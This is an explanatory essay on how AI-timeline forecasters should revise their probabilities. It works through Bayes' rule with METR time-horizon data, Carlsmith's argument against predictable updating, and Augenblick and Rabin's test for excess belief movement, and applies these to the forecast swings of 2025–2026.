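The slower rate could still be right, because the measurement is imprecise. If measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, the slower rate is right only if the measurement was off by 0.64 doublings, or 1.29 standard deviations. The curve at that point is 44% as high as at its centre (e^(−1.29²/2) = 0.44), so the result is 1 ÷ 0.44, or 2.3, times as likely under the faster rate. This moves the odds from 1:1 to 2.3:1, a 70% chance that the faster rate is right.

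A noisier measurement makes the same result much weaker evidence:

| Standard deviation of the error | How many times likelier under the faster rate | New chance of the faster rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 doublings | 27 | 96% |
| 0.5 doublings | 2.3 | 70% |
| 1 doubling | 1.2 | 55% |

The bottom row may be the most realistic for a single recent model. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, spans 3.7 doublings. If it is a 95% interval, the standard deviation is nearly one doubling. Some of that error cancels when forecasters compare two models, because METR gives both the same tasks. Waiting a year also helps, because the two rates then predict 3 and 1.7 doublings. A single reading of 3 with an error of 0.5 would raise the probability of the faster rate from 50% to 96%.

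The forecaster then has to convert the revised probability into a revised date. A milestone eight doublings away would take 32 months at the faster rate and 56 at the slower one. The average wait falls from 44 months at even odds to about 39 once the faster rate has a 70% chance. The evidence therefore justifies moving the date about five months earlier. A forecaster who adopted the faster rate outright would move it twelve months earlier.

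Someone who had given the faster rate a 10% chance should raise that to 20% on the same evidence, so two people can both revise their forecasts correctly and still disagree.

### When nothing has happened yet

A forecaster's median can move later simply because time passes and the milestone hasn't arrived, with no other evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2030. If 2027 ends without it, 70% of the original probability is left. Half of that is 35%, so the new median is the date by which the forecaster originally gave a 65% chance of arrival (30% + 35%). If that date was the end of 2034, the median moves four years later. The chance of arrival by the end of 2030 falls from 50% to 20 ÷ 70, or about 29%.

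This revision follows from the old forecast, so it is not an admission of error. The forecaster could have written in advance, "If nothing happens by the end of 2027, my median will be 2034." If they later say 2034, they have not changed their mind. If they say 2038, they now expect slower progress than before, and if they still say 2030, they either expect faster progress or have forgotten to update. The quiet year also doesn't show that 30% was too high, since events with a 30% chance usually don't happen.

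When an event doesn't happen by the date forecasters expected, those who were most confident have to revise their timelines the most. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave chances between 35% and 65% that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028 if nobody deliberately slowed down. If 2027 passes without a slowdown or such an AI, the author who gave 35% should move their median to the date by which they had previously given a 67.5% chance of arrival, and the author who gave 65% should move theirs to the date by which they had given 82.5%. Because these distributions have long tails, the second author's median could move by many years, and newspapers may well report that as a collapse of the forecast.

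However, the passing of a year without AGI explains very little of the shift towards later forecasts in 2025. Suppose someone gave AGI a 4% chance of arriving that year. When it didn't, their median should have moved to the date by which they had previously given it a 52% chance of arriving. If they had put a 15% chance on the year around their median, that is a delay of less than two months. Kokotajlo's median moved by at least two years between April 2025 and January 2026, so he must have had other reasons.

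### Revisions that nobody should see coming

Forecasters who expect next year's evidence to raise their probability from 20% to 30% should say 30% now. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thought that many people, including himself, were breaking this rule when they estimated the danger of AI. He described people who became much more worried each time a better model came out, even when they had expected one.

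Carlsmith warned against a stricter version of the rule, in which a forecaster can't even predict the direction of a revision. Suppose someone is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and gives AI catastrophe a 50% chance if it is and a 10% chance if it isn't. Their overall probability of catastrophe is 42% (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%). It will probably rise by 8 points, but there is a 20% chance that it will fall by 32. The rule requires only that the average revision be zero, and it is, since 0.8 × 8 and 0.2 × 32 are both 6.4.

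The rule also limits large changes. A probability can't have more than a 50% chance of doubling, because its average future value would then be higher than its present value even if it fell to zero the rest of the time. Likewise, it can't have more than a 10% chance of growing tenfold. Cotra's estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35% in two years. In 2020 a consistent forecaster could have given such a rise at most a 43% chance (15 ÷ 35), so one rise of this size is not suspicious.

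A revision that is larger than the new evidence justifies can still be an improvement if the old estimate was wrong. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%. Together these implied that, if such AI were built, he would be about 92% confident of avoiding catastrophe. He realised that he would be far more frightened than that, and soon more than doubled his estimate of the risk. He was not sure that he had received enough new evidence to justify the change, and suspected that the old number had simply been wrong. In such cases he advises saying "oops" and adopting the better number, rather than holding the estimate down for the sake of consistency.

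The rule against drift applies to the probability of a fixed event, not to a median. In the example with a 30% chance of arrival by 2027, the forecaster can be 70% sure that the median will move to a later date. But the probability of arrival by the end of 2030 has a 30% chance of rising to 100% and a 70% chance of falling to about 29%, which average out to the current 50%.

However, real forecasters do seem to keep revising in the same direction. Todd found that almost every group had underestimated progress over 18 months, and Cotra's forecasts were repeatedly too low. If the direction was predictable, they could have made the revisions at the start.

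One reader of Carlsmith's essay defended such forecasters by comparing them with financial markets, whose expectations about interest rates can seem to change in a predictable direction. This can be rational when people are learning about something that changes slowly. Similarly, in the time-horizon example, if the true doubling time is 4 months and readings at six and twelve months match it exactly, the forecaster's probability for that rate rises from 50% to 70% to 98%. Someone who knew the true rate could predict both revisions, but the forecaster can't, because the slower rate might still be right.

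A shared mistake can have the same effect. Another reader recalled an argument from around 2018 to 2021, based on OpenAI's claim that the computation used in training was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate a training run would cost about $1 trillion by 2025, so growth would have to stop, and AI would stall unless AGI came first. The doubling time was actually roughly 6 to 10 months, so growth could last longer, and each unit of computation had produced more progress than people thought. Everyone who had accepted the argument then had a reason to revise their timelines in the same direction.

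This defence gets weaker with each surprise. A forecaster who is learning should raise their estimate of the growth rate until their forecasts are too low about as often as they are too high. In the example, a year of fairly good data is enough. A forecaster whose numbers are still too low after several years either gave fast growth far too little probability at the start or is learning too slowly.

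### Measuring how much a forecaster moves

Some forecasters change direction repeatedly instead of drifting. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, give a test for this that doesn't require judging the evidence. It compares movement, the sum of the squared changes in a probability p, with the fall in uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p). Uncertainty is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a consistent forecaster, movement and the fall in uncertainty are equal in expectation, so people who change their minds a lot should, on average, end up more certain.

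For a single change from p to q, the difference between the two quantities simplifies to:

*(p − q)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)*

A consistent forecaster's expected value of q is p, so the right-hand side averages zero.

Here is the sum for someone who goes from 50% to 30% and back:

| Change | Squared movement | Fall in p(1 − p) | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 30% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
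| 30% to 50% | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.08 |
| Total | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |

The forecaster has moved by 0.08 and is no more certain than before. All the excess comes from the return to 50%. The formula always gives zero for a change that starts at 50%, so the test can't detect an overreaction from that point, however large.

This one path proves little, because movement and the fall in uncertainty have to match only on average. Augenblick and Rabin describe someone who starts at 50% and sees two clues, each correct three-quarters of the time. If the clues conflict, which happens three times in eight, a rational person might go from 50% to 25% and back to 50%. The excess movement is then 0.125, more than in the table. If the clues agree, the person ends at 10% or 90% and has moved 0.075 less than their uncertainty has fallen. Over many repetitions, the two cases cancel out.

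If movement is measured as the sum of squared changes in probability, a forecaster who starts at 50% should expect a total of 0.25 by the time the answer is known. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a consistent forecaster's total will exceed 2.69 no more than 5% of the time, and their simulations suggest that the real 5% cutoff is about 1.31. Someone who kept going from 50% to 30% and back would need 17 round trips to exceed 1.31.

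Published medians are even harder to test. Augenblick and Rabin show that for a series of expected values, such as expected dates, any pattern of jumps could be likely unless readers also know how uncertain the person was. The same problem affects medians. A two-year move is large for someone whose 80% interval covers five years, but small for Kokotajlo, whose interval in early 2026 ran from 2027 to after 2050. A forecaster also doesn't have to become more certain every year. When a reader asked whether another year of data should narrow the forecast for the Automated Coder, the AI Futures Project replied that on average it should, "or else we're messing something up". But the range could easily widen if the date moved later, because the group expects growth in chips and staff to slow over time.

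With enough data, the test does find mistakes. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 3,408 volunteers who had forecast 291 geopolitical events. The volunteers moved their forecasts about 20% more than their gains in certainty justified, and those who moved them too much in the first half of a year tended to do so in the second half too. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If AI forecasters do the same, they could overreact to every model release and still underestimate progress for years.

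### The swing of 2025 and 2026

Several forecasters moved to later dates in 2025 and to earlier ones in 2026. Kokotajlo's record looks much like the path in the table. In April 2025 his median for AGI was 2028, so he gave it at least a 50% chance by the end of 2028. By early 2026 he had lowered that to 27%. By November 2026 it was probably above 50% again, since everyone in his group gave AGI at least a 35% chance by the end of 2027 and he was the most bullish of them. Part of the increase comes from the group's decision in August to assume no slowdown.

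Greenblatt's probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 went from roughly 30% to 15% to 26%. His total movement is 0.035, about twice the fall in his uncertainty. But someone who starts at 30% should expect a movement of 0.21 before the question is settled, and his movement so far is only a sixth of that. The arithmetic doesn't show that either man was inconsistent, so any argument that they overreacted depends on what evidence they had.

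The move to later dates probably followed the public mood. Wiblin points out that GPT-5 was on the existing trend in August 2025, although the public considered it a flop. That October, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and said they would need another decade. Two months later, he said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin was finishing a video about why timelines were getting longer when opinion reversed. The Epoch Capabilities Index had shown no slowdown. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* concluded that the year's benchmark results gave forecasters as a group little reason to change their views.

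Some changes in stated views involve no new evidence. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's April update first placed their own views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After looking at the numbers again, they said they were close to Lifland on both main milestones and that their views "aren't that stable".

Other changes in 2025 were justified. The formula that titotal had criticised was still wrong despite the good news about AI in 2026, and METR's trial with programmers was a good reason to expect less help from AI. The forecasters then got new evidence in early 2026, when agents became useful for long projects and revenue grew very quickly.

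Wiblin's revision shows how to separate news from what a forecaster already expected. He moved his timeline about a year earlier, partly because useful agents had arrived about a year sooner than he would have guessed. Time horizons were still doubling every four months, but he had expected that, so it did not change his forecast. The AI Futures Project had been assuming 5.5 months, so it reasonably treated the four-month doubling as news.

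Wiblin also withdrew a reason for expecting later dates. In January he had argued that more than half of the gains in 2025 might have come from letting models use more computation on each question, which would eventually make them too expensive. A later analysis by Redwood Research found that AI's cost had stayed at about 3% of a human's as the tasks got longer. This part of his revision corrected a misreading rather than responding to a change in AI.

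Later revisions help to separate the two explanations. If forecasters overreact, they should tend to reverse course as new evidence arrives, and if they underreact, they should tend to move further in the same direction. Augenblick and Rabin note that looking for such reversals may work better than their own test when people correct an overreaction quickly. The forecasters largely undid their 2025 move within months. In April 2026 they shortened their timelines, then shortened them slightly more in August and much more in November. Most likely, they made some justified corrections in 2025 and then went too far, while their April 2026 revision was, if anything, too small. This judgement is tentative because there was only one turning point and the forecasters were reading the same evidence and one another's work.

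The November revision is too recent to judge this way, but Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much METR's report should count. If METR's range of 1.3x to 3x for Anthropic's acceleration is an 80% interval on a logarithmic scale, METR would be about 2.4 times as likely to estimate 2x if the true figure were 2x as if it were 1.3x. Someone who thought those two figures equally likely before the report should now be about 70% confident of 2x, similar to the result in the example of six months of data.

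Kokotajlo gave the Superhuman AI Researcher an even chance of arriving before 2029, and three months later thought it would probably arrive in 2027. A change this large makes more sense if today's acceleration will cause further acceleration, as the group's model assumes, so a reader who doubts the model should revise their own forecast less.

A temporary jump can also look like lasting acceleration. According to Wiblin, Claude Mythos Preview delivered roughly six months of progress in three, but Anthropic's models improved at the old rate for the next two months. He thought the jump probably came from training an unusually large model, but said that two data points were too few to be sure and that nobody should be shocked if the next release showed progress speeding up again.

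### What further record would decide

The November revision will look more warranted if progress stays fast over several releases. If the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by the 15.5 points a year that Cotra had extrapolated, it would go from 174 in November 2026 to about 190 in November 2027. At the pace since January 2026, about 24 points a year, it would reach 198. After six months the gap would be about four points, which one unusually good or bad model could hide.

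Readers could judge the forecasters themselves only if the forecasters published probabilities for the same milestone and deadline at every update, with the same assumption about slowdowns. Forecasters could also say in advance what they would believe if, for example, the index reached 182 or 186 by May. Readers could then compare the actual revision with the promised one without guessing how surprising the news was.

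A few such questions would still not be enough. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin use their main test only when the total movement is at least 3. Twelve independent questions that start at 50% should produce about that much by the time they resolve. Even then, the test would miss most moderate overreactions. In their simulations of people who overreacted moderately to each new piece of evidence, it detected the overreaction 10% of the time with 10 series of forecasts and 62% with 100. Forecasters could build a record that long with questions that resolve within months, but not with one question about AGI.
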